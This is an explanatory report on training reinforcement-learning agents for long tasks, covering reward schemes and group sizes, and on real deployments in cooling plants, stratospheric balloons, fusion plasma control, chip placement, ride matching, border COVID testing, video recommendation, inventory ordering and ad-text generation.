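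Shortening the horizon can also deprive the agent of successes it needs to learn from. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained web agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps per attempt. With a limit of 5, the agent learned quickly and then got worse, because it saw only the successes that were possible within five steps. Agents with longer limits learned more slowly and erratically, but they ended up ahead on a complicated content-management site that required exploration. The limit made little difference on a simpler discussion site.

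Training itself can also lengthen a task. In *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), agents solved Sudoku puzzles that required at least 5, 10 or 15 moves. With group-relative training, they took more and more turns beyond the minimum, but with an alternative training method they stayed close to it. The two methods sampled the model's actions with different settings during training, which may explain part of the gap.

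### Credit for partial progress

Subgoals work in Sudoku because a program can check each block. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to tasks that come with one worked solution. They break the solution into intermediate results, such as the lemmas of a proof, and count how many an attempt has reached. The reward for each segment of the attempt is the increase in that count.

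Their theorem compares reward schemes by signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the average gradient divided by its typical random error. The number of attempts needed for a given precision rises with the inverse square of this ratio. For a task with n intermediate results, each reached with probability p once its prerequisites are in place, the ratios scale as follows:

- **One reward for the final answer:** pⁿᐟ².
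- **One score for the fraction of results reached:** 1/√n.
- **Separate credit for each segment:** no worse than 1/log n.

The first expression holds because success is rare. An attempt succeeds with probability P = pⁿ and scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. When P is small, this score has a mean of P and a standard deviation of about √P, so the ratio is about √P, or pⁿᐟ². Suppose that p is 90% and the task grows from 10 intermediate results to 100. With a reward for the final answer alone, the agent needs about 13,000 times as many attempts. With a single score for the fraction of results reached, it needs 10 times as many, and with credit for each segment, at most about 4 times as many. If the subproblems are entirely independent, credit for each segment becomes more precise as the number of subproblems grows.

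Partial credit can reward the wrong behavior. An agent that always reaches nine out of ten results but never finishes would earn more than one that finishes half the time and otherwise achieves nothing. Fu and colleagues give full credit to any attempt that reaches the final answer, even if it skips the listed results. They prove that the best policy is then the same as under an outcome reward, if some policy reaches the answer essentially every time. That condition may not hold in slow real-world tasks such as running a shop, where a year can go badly even under an excellent policy.

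In synthetic tasks, such as a series of arithmetic puzzles that all had to be solved correctly, the advantage over outcome rewards grew exponentially with task length, as the theorem predicts. The success rates below are for generated word problems, where difficulty is the number of links between the given facts and the answer. All methods trained Qwen3-1.7B on 400 million tokens.

| Training signal | 8 links | 16 links | 24 links |
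|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Fraction of results reached, one score per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Results reached, credit for each quarter of the attempt | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the short problems, credit per segment was slightly worse than a reward for the final answer. At 24 links it doubled the success rate, while a single partial score brought no improvement. Results on real mathematics were mixed. The method scored 37.9% against 35.4% for outcome rewards on one competition test, and 53.5% against 56.0% on another. It helped most clearly on problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 trials, where outcome rewards provided almost no training signal.

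None of these problems was slow, and all of them had a worked solution to break into parts. Nobody has such a solution for a new experiment or a company's first year. The method also depends on a language model to judge which results an attempt has reached.

Credit for individual steps can mislead when attempts are few. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a situation that eight attempts reached in a simulated household. Seven took one action, and six of those succeeded. The eighth took a different action and happened to succeed. If the training algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each result and divides by the standard deviation, each success gets an advantage of 0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. The common action then averages −0.05 and the rare one 0.38, so training favours the rare action on the evidence of a single attempt.

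Such lopsided groups rose from 9% to 28% of the comparable situations during training. Li and colleagues reduced the problem by moving estimates based on few attempts towards the group's average. With the smaller of two models, this raised success rates by 5.2 percentage points on household tasks and 7.3 on simulated shopping. Slow tasks would make the problem worse because they allow fewer attempts at each decision.

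### More attempts, with one score at the end

*Explore More, Drift Less* (September 2026) argues that a single final score can be enough for long interactive tasks. It attributes the apparent ceiling of outcome rewards to two faults in common training practice. Developers run too few attempts at each task, so the hardest tasks rarely produce a mixed group. They also train repeatedly on a small set of tasks, which narrows the policy until it stops exploring.

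If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of n attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 5% success rate, 34% of groups of 8 are mixed in this way, compared with 81% of groups of 32. The proposed recipe therefore uses groups of 32 and keeps the hardest tasks. It makes only one update from each batch and adds a small penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities.

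The main test was AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday applications that an agent operates by writing code. Training used 90 tasks, each attempted 32 times in each of 90 rounds, or 259,200 attempts of up to 50 turns. After about 10 rounds, at least one of the 32 attempts at each task succeeded. Training raised Qwen3-14B's success rate on new tasks from 22.8% to 79.5%, and allowing the trained model 100 turns raised it to 83.2%. A single run submitted to the public leaderboard scored 86.9%, the highest at that time, whereas the untrained model solved only 58.9% of the tasks even with four tries at each. Training a smaller model on the same principles raised its success rate at repairing real software from 31.3% to 47.9%.

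To find out which parts of the recipe mattered, the researchers changed one at a time and trained again from scratch:

| Change | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two updates from each batch instead of one | 17.4 |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | 16.4 |
| No penalty for departing from the original model | 7.0 |
| Leaving out the hardest tasks | 6.0 |
| Averaging within each attempt first, so that tokens in long attempts count less | 5.4 |
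| Partial credit for the fraction of final tests passed | 1.8 |

Each row comes from a single training run. The smaller groups also cut the total number of attempts to a quarter, so the lack of mixed groups doesn't explain all of the 16.4 points. The loss from a second update is surprisingly large, given that DeepSeek divided each set of attempts among 16 updates when it trained R1-Zero and still achieved large gains. If this result holds up, it would be a problem for slow tasks, where developers want to get as much as possible out of every attempt.

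This is strong evidence that outcome rewards can train an agent over dozens of turns, and that some earlier failures came from small groups. But the remedy for small groups is to make more attempts, so longer tasks may still need more of them. The recipe suits slow tasks in one respect, because it needs only 90 successive rounds. If 2,880 attempts could run at once, those rounds would take 45 days with 12-hour attempts and more than 22 years with three-month attempts.

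Partial credit had little effect in AppWorld, where it was a single number given at the end of the attempt. Fu and colleagues found that a number of that kind did not help on the 24-link word problems either, but separate credit for each part of the attempt did. The starting points also differed. The AppWorld model already succeeded at more than a fifth of its test tasks, so 32 attempts were usually enough to produce a mixed group. On a thousand-step task at 99% reliability per step, the same approach would need groups of about 37,000 attempts. For a task that long, developers need credit for parts of the work, or a model that starts with far fewer errors.

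## Where has reinforcement learning run physical equipment?

Engineers have used reinforcement learning to run cooling plants, steer balloons in the stratosphere and control the magnets of fusion devices. Physical equipment often provides a measure of progress during the task, which a long task with one final score lacks. A cooling plant's meter records energy use every few minutes, and a balloon's operators always know how far it has drifted. Engineers have also used reinforcement learning to arrange the parts of computer chips, which is design work rather than live operation but can take people months.

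### Cooling data centres and commercial buildings

In 2016, Google reported that following a neural network's recommendations had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics later faulted the claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. By 2018, Google had moved from recommendations to automatic control. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a program that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts the effects of possible settings, and chooses the one that uses the least energy while staying within safety limits.

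A fuller account of a similar algorithm comes from Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane tested it at a university and at a complex of shops, flats and a clinic. Each site has chillers, which refrigerate water, and cooling towers, which release the heat outdoors. Trane's existing controller ran them by fixed rules. The new system worked in four steps:

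1. Every five minutes, it recorded temperatures, water flows and which machines were on. The agent used 50 of the 176 available measurements.
2. Ten neural networks predicted what would follow from a proposed action. Each estimated the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that 24 restricted readings, such as water temperatures, would reach. The system retrained the networks every day.
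3. The program generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all of which obeyed the 59 rules on permitted actions. It discarded those that the networks expected to push a reading past its limit, and normally chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use from the rest.
4. The building's own control system checked the chosen settings and could change them before they reached the machines. An operator had to switch the agent on and could switch it off at any time. The plant went back to Trane's rules automatically if the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action.

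The ten networks started from different random weights, so the spread of their predictions indicates how uncertain those predictions are. Suppose they predict 400 kilowatts for one setting, with a standard deviation of 10, and 395 for another, with a standard deviation of 30. The agent normally adds the standard deviation to the prediction, compares 410 with 425, and chooses the first setting. In 5% of its decisions, or about 14 a day, it explores by subtracting the standard deviation instead. The figures are then 390 and 365, so the agent is more likely to choose the second, less familiar setting. The agent also adds one standard deviation when it checks predicted readings against their upper limits.

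Accounts differ on whether Google's data-centre system was reinforcement learning. The 2024 review calls it that, but Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case. The disagreement is understandable because the system resembles an older method, *model-predictive control*, which also predicts the results of possible actions and picks the best. That method uses an explicit model of how the plant moves from one state to the next, and plans again at every step. The networks at Luo's two sites estimated energy use directly, without predicting the intermediate states. With a look-ahead of only three decisions, the two methods are close in practice. The better reason to call the trials reinforcement learning is that the agent retrained daily on the results of its own choices.

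The old controller's records were hard to learn from. The engineers had less than a year of them, and many settings hardly ever changed because the controller followed fixed rules. The networks learned to predict energy use from the plant's condition alone and ignored the proposed action. An ordinary accuracy score could not reveal this fault, so the engineers changed one setting at a time and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as cooling experts expected. They also cut the number of inputs. Eventually they trained only on data collected while the agent was in control, although the old controller had supplied about ten times as much. One plant produces around 300 samples a day, so collecting a million would take more than nine years.

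The engineers also did not let the agent make the slowest decisions. A chiller could start or stop at most once every two hours, and a handwritten rule set how many ran. The agent did not control the order in which the chillers take turns, which can change only every few weeks. Although the trials lasted months, the agent only had to learn what its actions did within the next 15 minutes.

To compare the agent with Trane's controller, the engineers alternated them daily for three months at each site. They excluded the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept readings within their limits about as reliably. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so the saving might be larger compared with an average plant. But the agent saved less in hot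 weather with heavy demand, when the machines were close to full capacity, so the saving over a whole year could be smaller. At one site the saving grew during the trial, but Luo and colleagues could not separate the effect of learning from the effects of software fixes and cooler weather.

Rawat describes this work as two field trials rather than a lasting rollout. Other groups have since used learned controllers. The *Digital Twin-Based* paper cites a 2025 report of an agent, trained on a fixed set of records, that achieved energy savings of 14–21% in a working data centre. The 2024 review lists a system for the telecommunications company TELUS and a 15,000-square-metre building in northern Europe whose agents were trained in a simulator. Measured savings are more useful than the accuracy scores many studies report. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026),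 a review, found that researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy to energy saved.

### Keeping balloons in place

Loon, a sister company of Google, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. The balloons had no engines and could only rise, sink or stay at the same height, so they steered by finding a height where the wind blew in a useful direction. The flight controller had to choose minute by minute, with incomplete knowledge of the winds, on flights that typically lasted hundreds of days. Candido, Loon's chief technology officer, estimated that there were roughly 3⁹⁶⁰ possible sequences of 960 decisions, with three options for each decision.

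No company could train on real flights of that length. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) reports that the agent that steered Loon's balloons practised in the company's own simulator for tens of millions of flight hours, or thousands of years, in a few weeks. It used Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward still to come after each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The reward depended on staying within 50 km of a chosen point. Loon added a separate safety layer around the agent's choices. The balloons ran on solar energy, so steering left less power for the communications equipment.

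The first flight test took place over Peru in July 2019. One balloon used the learned controller, and another nearby used StationSeeker, which Loon's engineers had refined by hand over many years. The balloon with the learned controller stayed closer to the target throughout, though with a single pair of balloons the difference could have been luck. Loon then ran a group of balloons over the Pacific for 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours, at a location where StationSeeker was known to do well. The learned controller kept its balloons in range more often and used less power. StationSeeker tended to rush towards the target and overshoot, while the learned controller let its balloons drift within range and saved power for larger corrections.

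Loon put the controller into normal service, which Candido believed was the first use of reinforcement learning in a production aerospace system. The controller was in service only briefly because Loon closed in 2021, for reasons unrelated to the flight tests. The work survives in Loon's published flight data and in a public simulator for researchers, which *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) introduced.

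It is less clear whether the task needed reinforcement learning. Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, wrote that uncertain winds and the need for real-time decisions ruled out conventional control techniques. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025) disputes this, pointing out that researchers have rarely compared reinforcement learning with other methods on this task and that model-predictive control handles wind well in other aerospace applications. The Pacific flights show that the learned controller beat a good handmade one, but not that it would beat the best alternative.

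### Controlling plasma in fusion devices

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that uses magnets to hold a plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas, in place. The controller has to adjust the magnets many times a second, within the limits of the coils and their power supplies. Each run, called a discharge, is short, but time on a tokamak is scarce and a badly controlled plasma can damage the walls.

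Degrave and colleagues (*Nature*, 2022) used reinforcement learning to train a magnetic plasma controller in simulation, then ran it on the TCV tokamak in Switzerland. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* that the approach still had significant drawbacks compared with traditional feedback control. The plasma did not match the requested properties accurately enough, some error remained after it settled, and training took too long for each new task. They changed the agent and its training to improve all three, and new experiments on TCV confirmed the simulation results. They presented this as a step towards routine use.

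In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), another group reported the first use of deep reinforcement learning for magnetic control on DIII-D, a mid-size American tokamak. Conventional controllers first reconstruct the shape of the plasma from magnetic measurements, and the learned one skips that calculation. The group says that its controllers, which had no practice discharges on the machine, reached their targets from the first discharge without further tuning and kept control during sudden disturbances. Control was noticeably better when the training simulator reproduced changes in the plasma's temperature and pressure as well as its magnetic shape.

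Work on other tokamaks has followed. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites controllers for the EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U devices, though at least one EXL-50U study took place in a simulator calibrated with experimental data. Reinforcement learning also competes with other neural-network methods. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) describes one such controller, which shaped the plasma precisely in experiments on TCV. Its developers, too, list routine operation as future work.

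### Arranging the parts of a chip

A computer chip contains large blocks called macros, many of them memory, and a far greater number of small standard cells. Their positions affect the chip's wiring length, power use and speed. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, wrote that producing a manufacturable layout took engineers months of intense effort. Their agent took under six hours, and they judged its layouts superior or comparable to human ones on all key measures. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

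The agent places one macro at a time on a grid. Nothing sets a pace for its decisions, since it works on a description of the chip rather than on a running machine. When the last macro is in place, another program positions the clusters of small cells, and the agent receives a single reward, the negative of this cost:

cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

Each term is a quick estimate. Google's public software gives density a weight of 1 by default, but Google engineers advised outside researchers to use ½, the weight used here. An arrangement that does not fit gets a fixed penalty. A program can calculate these terms without building anything, so the agent can make many attempts. The public software is set to 256 attempts per round, so 400 rounds produce about 100,000 complete layouts.

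The dispute is about whether simpler methods do as well as the agent. One such method, *simulated annealing*, makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. At first it also accepts some that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't settle on a poor one too early. In 2022, a group inside Google claimed that well-implemented annealing beat the agent. Researchers led by Cheng and Kahng reached a similar conclusion with public test designs in 2023.

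In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that the 2023 study had not run their method properly. They said it had not trained the agent on other chips before giving it a new one. In their own test, an agent without this pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the result that a pre-trained agent reached in six. They said the study had also used 26 programs to collect experience instead of the original 512, stopped training too early, and tested on older manufacturing technologies. They added that an internal Google committee had decided that the 2022 paper's data did not support its claims.

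Cheng and Kahng's group then repeated its study with most of these objections in mind. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, the revised version of Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), used Google's released pre-trained model, 256 programs to collect training data, twice the recommended number of training rounds and some 7-nanometre designs. Across nine combinations of design and technology, annealing had the lower cost-function value in six and the shorter wiring in seven. AlphaChip did better in six on total timing shortfall, the sum of the delays on signal paths that are too slow for the chip's intended speed. The table shows results for one of the larger designs, a four-core processor in an older 45-nanometre technology.

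| Method | Wiring | Power | Total timing shortfall | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, practised model | 33.2 m | 4,569 mW | 1,487 ns | 21,507 CPU-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 m | 4,512 mW | 3,013 ns | 896 CPU-hours |
| Commercial tool | 23.1 m | 4,429 mW | 356 ns | 2.6 CPU-hours |
| Human experts | 25.9 m | 4,470 mW | 322 ns | Under 12 hours |

The computing figure for AlphaChip counts one GPU as ten CPUs. AlphaChip did relatively better on a smaller processor, where its timing was close to that of the human experts in the same technology. Training first on other chips did not clearly save time on that processor, but it let training succeed on a version four times as large, where an agent without that earlier training failed.

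Cheng and colleagues also tested the cost formula by comparing how 30 layouts with good scores ranked by cost and how they ranked after a commercial tool had completed the design. The agreement was 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total timing shortfall, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Among good layouts, a lower cost was therefore a poor predictor of which chip would be faster. Annealing has the same weakness because it minimizes the same cost.

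Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since Goldie and colleagues invented AlphaChip and Kahng was the senior author of an older placement program that Goldie's team had claimed to beat. The inventors' best evidence comes from Google's chips. They report that three successive versions of the TPU, Google's AI processor, used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts, and that another processor used seven. In a blind internal comparison in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with several ties, but licence terms prevent Google from publishing the details. By the inventors' account, *Nature* reviewed the work again after complaints and upheld it in 2024. Cheng and colleagues counter that the data and code needed to reproduce the original results were still not fully available in November 2025.

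Google's repeated use is good evidence that the layouts are fit for production, since a poor layout would harm an expensive product. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says that the agent's share of the work has grown with each chip generation. But outsiders cannot check how much better the agent's layouts were than the alternatives. The public tests give no reason to think that reinforcement learning is the best or cheapest way to place macros in general.

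### How the four cases got enough experience

| Case | Time between decisions | Source of training data | Compared with | Reported result | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cooling | 5 minutes | Controller's logs, then the agent's own operation | Trane's rules, on alternate days | 9% and 13% less energy | Two field trials; other groups run later systems |
| Balloons | Minutes | Tens of millions of simulated hours | StationSeeker, on similar flights | More time in range, less power | In service until Loon closed in 2021 |
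| Plasma control | Well under a second | Simulator | Conventional feedback control | On target at first discharge on DIII-D | Experiments on several tokamaks |
| Chip placement | No fixed pace | Practice on earlier chips, scored by a program | Annealing, commercial tools, experts | Disputed | In use at Google |

Only the cooling agent learned mainly from live equipment, which was possible because the meter provided useful feedback within 15 minutes. The others relied on simulators, which take a lot of work to build. Loon could base its simulator on a decade of flight experience, and fusion researchers could base theirs on well-tested physics. Rawat names this reliance on accurate simulators as one of the main limits on where reinforcement learning succeeds.

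Limits on the live equipment made the trials acceptable, but writing them down took a great deal of work. Building managers can usually tell whether a situation is wrong, but none of them had ever listed every rule in a form that a program could apply. Some of the rules they supplied for the cooling trials contradicted each other and left the agent with no permitted action. When that happened, Trane's controller could take over, but a new business has no such fallback.

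In cooling, ballooning and fusion, the agent took over from an automatic controller. In chip placement, it was meant to replace months of human work, though that comparison is uncertain. The experts in Cheng and Kahng's study arranged the macros of each design in under 12 hours, so the months in the original claim presumably include many rounds of revision and checking. AlphaChip didn't have to wait for those rounds because its reward was based on a quick estimate of a layout's quality, not the finished chip's performance.

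## Where has reinforcement learning run services used by many people?

Each cooling plant in the previous section supplied only about 300 samples a day, while a service with many users makes thousands of decisions at the same time. The ride-hailing company Lyft provides hundreds of millions of trips a year, or more than 500,000 a day, which is roughly the 512,000 attempts in the illustrative training run. Each decision affects a real person, but a poor one usually just delays them by a few minutes or gives them an irrelevant suggestion. The company has to make these decisions anyway, so using them for training adds little cost.

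Services with many users produce plenty of data. It is harder to tell whether a new policy is better, because users of the same service can affect one another, and companies tend to reward whatever they can measure quickly.

### Matching drivers to riders

Every few seconds, Lyft's software collects all unmatched requests and available drivers and pairs them up. Sending each rider the nearest car can waste time. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which driver A is three minutes from a rider and driver B is two minutes away. A moment later, a second rider appears, ten minutes from A and five from B. The two pick-ups take 12 minutes of driving in total if B went to the first rider, but only eight if A did. Each match also determines where a driver will next be free, which affects riders who haven't opened the app yet.

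Lyft's learned policy gives every possible match a score and picks the set of matches with the highest total. The score is the trip's advantage for the driver, with the critic's usual formula adjusted for cancellations and trip length:

advantage = r + (1 − p)(γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the expected fare, p is the chance of a cancellation and d is the length of the trip. V(s) is the value of the driver's current place and time, which is the average amount drivers go on to earn from that point. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. earns $300 and another earns $150, V(s) is $225.

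Suppose that driver can take a $25 fare to a suburb where the value is $190, or a $15 fare to an airport where it is $220. Ignoring cancellations and discounting, the suburb trip has an advantage of −$10 and the airport trip +$10, so the software ranks the airport trip higher despite its lower fare.

After each match, the software moves V(s) a little towards the fare plus the value of the destination. With a learning rate of 0.1, the airport trip would raise Oakland's value from $225 to $226. The software can make this update before the driver stops work because it uses the destination's value as an estimate of the rest of the day's earnings.

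Companies usually test a change by giving it to a random half of their users, which is called an A/B test. This doesn't work well in ride-hailing when both halves share the same drivers. Suppose 100 riders request a car and 80 drivers are free, so the old policy would serve 40 riders in each half. A new policy that only reserves drivers sooner might serve 45 riders in its own half and leave cars for only 35 in the other. The test would show 29% more rides under the new policy, although the total was still 80. The test can also understate a gain, because a new policy that leaves drivers in better places helps riders in both halves.

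Lyft instead used a *switchback test*, in which everyone in a region gets the old policy for one period and the new policy for the next. In the simplified design that Azagirre and colleagues describe, a random draw decides which policy runs in the first of two neighbouring time slots, and the other policy runs in the second. The following week reverses the order. The numbers below, invented to show why the reversal matters, give the share of requests for which no driver was available.

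| Slot | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 8 a.m. to noon | Old policy: 10% | New policy: 8.5% |
| Monday, noon to 4 p.m. | New policy: 4% | Old policy: 5% |

In data from the first week alone, the new policy seems to reduce failed requests by 60%, mainly because afternoons are quieter. Over both weeks, the average failure rate is 7.5% for the old policy and 6.25% for the new one, a reduction of 17%.

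After each switch, most of Lyft's measures took two or three hours to settle, because drivers changed position only as they took riders somewhere. So Lyft needed slots of more than four hours, and it discarded the data around each switch. A week has 168 one-hour slots but only 42 four-hour slots, so the test took much longer than usual.

Lyft ran the test across its cities in 2021. Requests with no available driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft then adopted the policy everywhere and estimated the extra revenue at over $30 million a year. The percentages come from a randomised comparison, but the revenue figure relies on Lyft's internal models. Nearly all the researchers worked at Lyft, and they give no margins of error for these results. A switchback test also can't detect effects that take longer than one slot to appear, such as drivers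 leaving the company after a few months.

The Chinese company DiDi had introduced reinforcement learning for ride matching earlier. Azagirre and colleagues explain that systems of this kind learned their values from a large set of past trips, then used them unchanged for a period such as a week before retraining. According to Li's *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022), DiDi's work won the 2019 Wagner Prize for operations research in practice. The prize is a sign that specialists found the system useful, but it doesn't show how much the system improved matching.

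### Choosing which travellers to test

In the summer of 2020, Greece had too few COVID-19 tests for everyone who arrived at its borders. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues) describes Eva, a system that chose whom to test. Greece tested about 17% of an estimated 41,830 households a day (Medical Xpress, 2021), or about 7,100.

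Eva used a *contextual bandit*, a simple form of reinforcement learning that treats each decision as a complete attempt. It bases each decision on context, here the traveller's country, region, age and gender, but ignores how the decision might change later situations, which is equivalent to setting the discount γ to 0. This simplification suits border testing because testing one traveller hardly changes who arrives the next day.

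Each day's testing decisions determine what data a testing system has the next day, which the University of Pennsylvania's *Targeted COVID-19 Testing at the Greek Border* calls a feedback loop. For example, if 5% of travellers from a region are infected, there is still a 77% chance that five tests will find nobody infected. If the system then stopped testing people from that region, it would get no new data to correct its mistake. The Greek system, Eva, therefore reserved some tests for groups about which it had little data. *Designing the Greek COVID-19 Testing System*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta, explains that Eva's designers also wanted reliable estimates of infection rates.

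Eva found 1.85 times as many asymptomatic infected travellers as random testing would have been expected to find, according to Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021). Eva also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on standard epidemiological measures. These comparisons rely on estimates of what the other methods would have found. Eva's designers were among the researchers who made the comparisons, so the evaluation was not independent, although *Nature* published the work.

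### Recommending videos

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes training YouTube's recommender, which chooses from millions of videos and learns from reactions such as clicks and watch time. The researchers could not train it in a simulator because they could not imitate its users realistically, and they could not update the live policy after every reaction. New data arrived only every several hours, and many records came from other recommenders with very different policies.

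Such records contain more reactions to whatever the earlier policies showed most often. Chen and colleagues corrected for this with the usual ratio of new to old probabilities. They trained part of the network to estimate the old probabilities because the system had not logged them.

Rawat describes a simulation from the study with ten items worth 1 to 10 points. The old policy shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without the correction, the new policy learns to show each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by its old frequency. It earns 5.5 on average, more than the old policy's 4 but the same as picking items at random. With the correction, the new policy finds the best item and earns 10.

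The exact correction would also multiply the ratios for all of a user's later recommendations. If each of 20 later choices is 1.2 times as likely under the new policy, the product is about 38, so a few records could dominate an update. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current choice, which introduces a small bias but reduces the noise. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trains a recommender only on recorded sessions and includes ratios from several steps.

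YouTube shows users several videos at once, so Chen and colleagues also adjusted the method to keep more than one good option. In a simulation with one item worth 10 points, another worth 9 and the rest worth 1, the standard correction put almost all the probability on the best item. The adjusted version split the probability roughly 60 to 40 between the top two.

Chen and colleagues report that both changes improved recommendations in Google's own live tests on YouTube. Splitting users into groups causes fewer problems there than at Lyft, because recommending a video to one viewer doesn't make it unavailable to another. Rawat warns against adding the reported gains together, because each version served as the control for the next.

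### Ordering stock by replaying past demand

An online shop may wait weeks for an order to arrive and longer to find out whether it ordered too much. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, avoided this wait by turning Amazon's old records into a simulator. For each product, the simulator replays the demand, prices and costs of the past week by week while the agent places its own orders. It then works out how much stock the agent would have had and how much it would have sold:

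weekly reward = price × min(demand, stock) − unit cost × units ordered

Replaying Amazon's records works if demand would have been the same whatever Amazon had ordered. That is plausible because customers don't see a retailer's orders to its suppliers. Madeka and colleagues also treat prices as outside the agent's control, mainly because Amazon matches competitors' prices. YouTube's records can't be replayed this way because they don't show how a user would have reacted to a video they never saw.

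Sales figures understate demand in weeks when a product sold out. Madeka and colleagues correct them using visits to the product's page. For example, if 1,000 visits while a product was in stock led to 80 sales, the conversion rate is 8%. Another 500 visits after it sold out then suggest 40 missed sales, so the estimated demand is 120.

The simulator's calculations are simple enough for a computer to work out how a small change in the policy would change the total reward. The agent, DirectBackprop, learns from these derivatives, which are less noisy than estimates from trying random orders and reinforcing the successful ones. The training records covered 104 weeks for each of 80,000 products, which amounts to 80,000 two-year attempts without any waiting.

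Researchers can use the same records to score any number of new policies. Madeka and colleagues prove a limit on the error of these scores, assuming that products are independent of one another and the records are complete. By their formula, 80,000 products are enough to score a million policies at once, each to within about 1% of the range of possible weekly rewards, with 95% confidence. By contrast, the data needed for a general reinforcement learning task can double with every additional decision in the worst case.

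They then tested the policies on 19 later weeks of data. The table gives each policy's reward as a share of what a retailer with perfect knowledge of the future would have earned, starting from the stock left by Amazon's standard ordering rule.

| Policy | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Standard ordering rule | 65.5% |
| Two common reinforcement learning algorithms | 70.5% and 71.2% |
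| Standard rule adjusted for delivery times | 74.3% |
| DirectBackprop | 79.3% |

DirectBackprop did best, but adjusting the standard rule achieved almost two-thirds of the same improvement without any reinforcement learning.

Amazon then tried DirectBackprop on real orders, randomly dividing 10,000 products between the agent and the standard rule for 26 weeks. The agent's products needed about 12% less stock, give or take 6 percentage points, with no detectable difference in revenue. This is strong evidence that skill learned from replayed demand can carry over to a real business, although Amazon ran and reported the trial itself. The trial didn't include the adjusted rule, which might also have saved stock.

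Replay becomes unreliable when the agent's decisions would have changed the recorded events. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) gives the example of deciding how much stock to keep in each region. If Los Angeles has run out of a product, a customer there may receive one from New York. If Los Angeles had kept more stock, the item would have come from there, and New York would have one more left. The records show only what happened, so the simulator needs a learned model to predict which warehouse would have sent the item.

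Amazon researchers have since extended this approach to perishable goods and products with two suppliers. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) build known features of good ordering policies into the network, so the agent does not have to learn them from data.

### Language models that learn from users

Meta has trained a language model on how people respond to advertisements. An advertiser writes a text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses which to use. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, started from a model that imitated well-written ads. They collected past ads that had run with several texts but the same image and audience. They then trained a second model, called a reward model, on pairs of these texts to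 predict which would get more clicks per view. The writing model produced new texts and learned from the reward model's scores, with penalties for writing too much and for moving too far from the original model.

The writing model could therefore write many trial ads without showing any to users. But it depended on the reward model's predictions, which were based on older ads written by people. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a single round of offline reinforcement learning, and suggest that repeated rounds using results from the model's own ads could help it discover new styles.

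In a ten-week test in 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either the trained model or the imitation model. The trained model raised the share of views that led to a click from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13% for that increase.

Advertisers with the trained model also created 18.5% more variations. Meta's system favours the variations that perform best, so part of the gain may have come from having more texts to choose from. Some of the additional clicks may also have been diverted from other ads, since advertisers compete for the same users' attention. All the researchers were current or former Meta employees.

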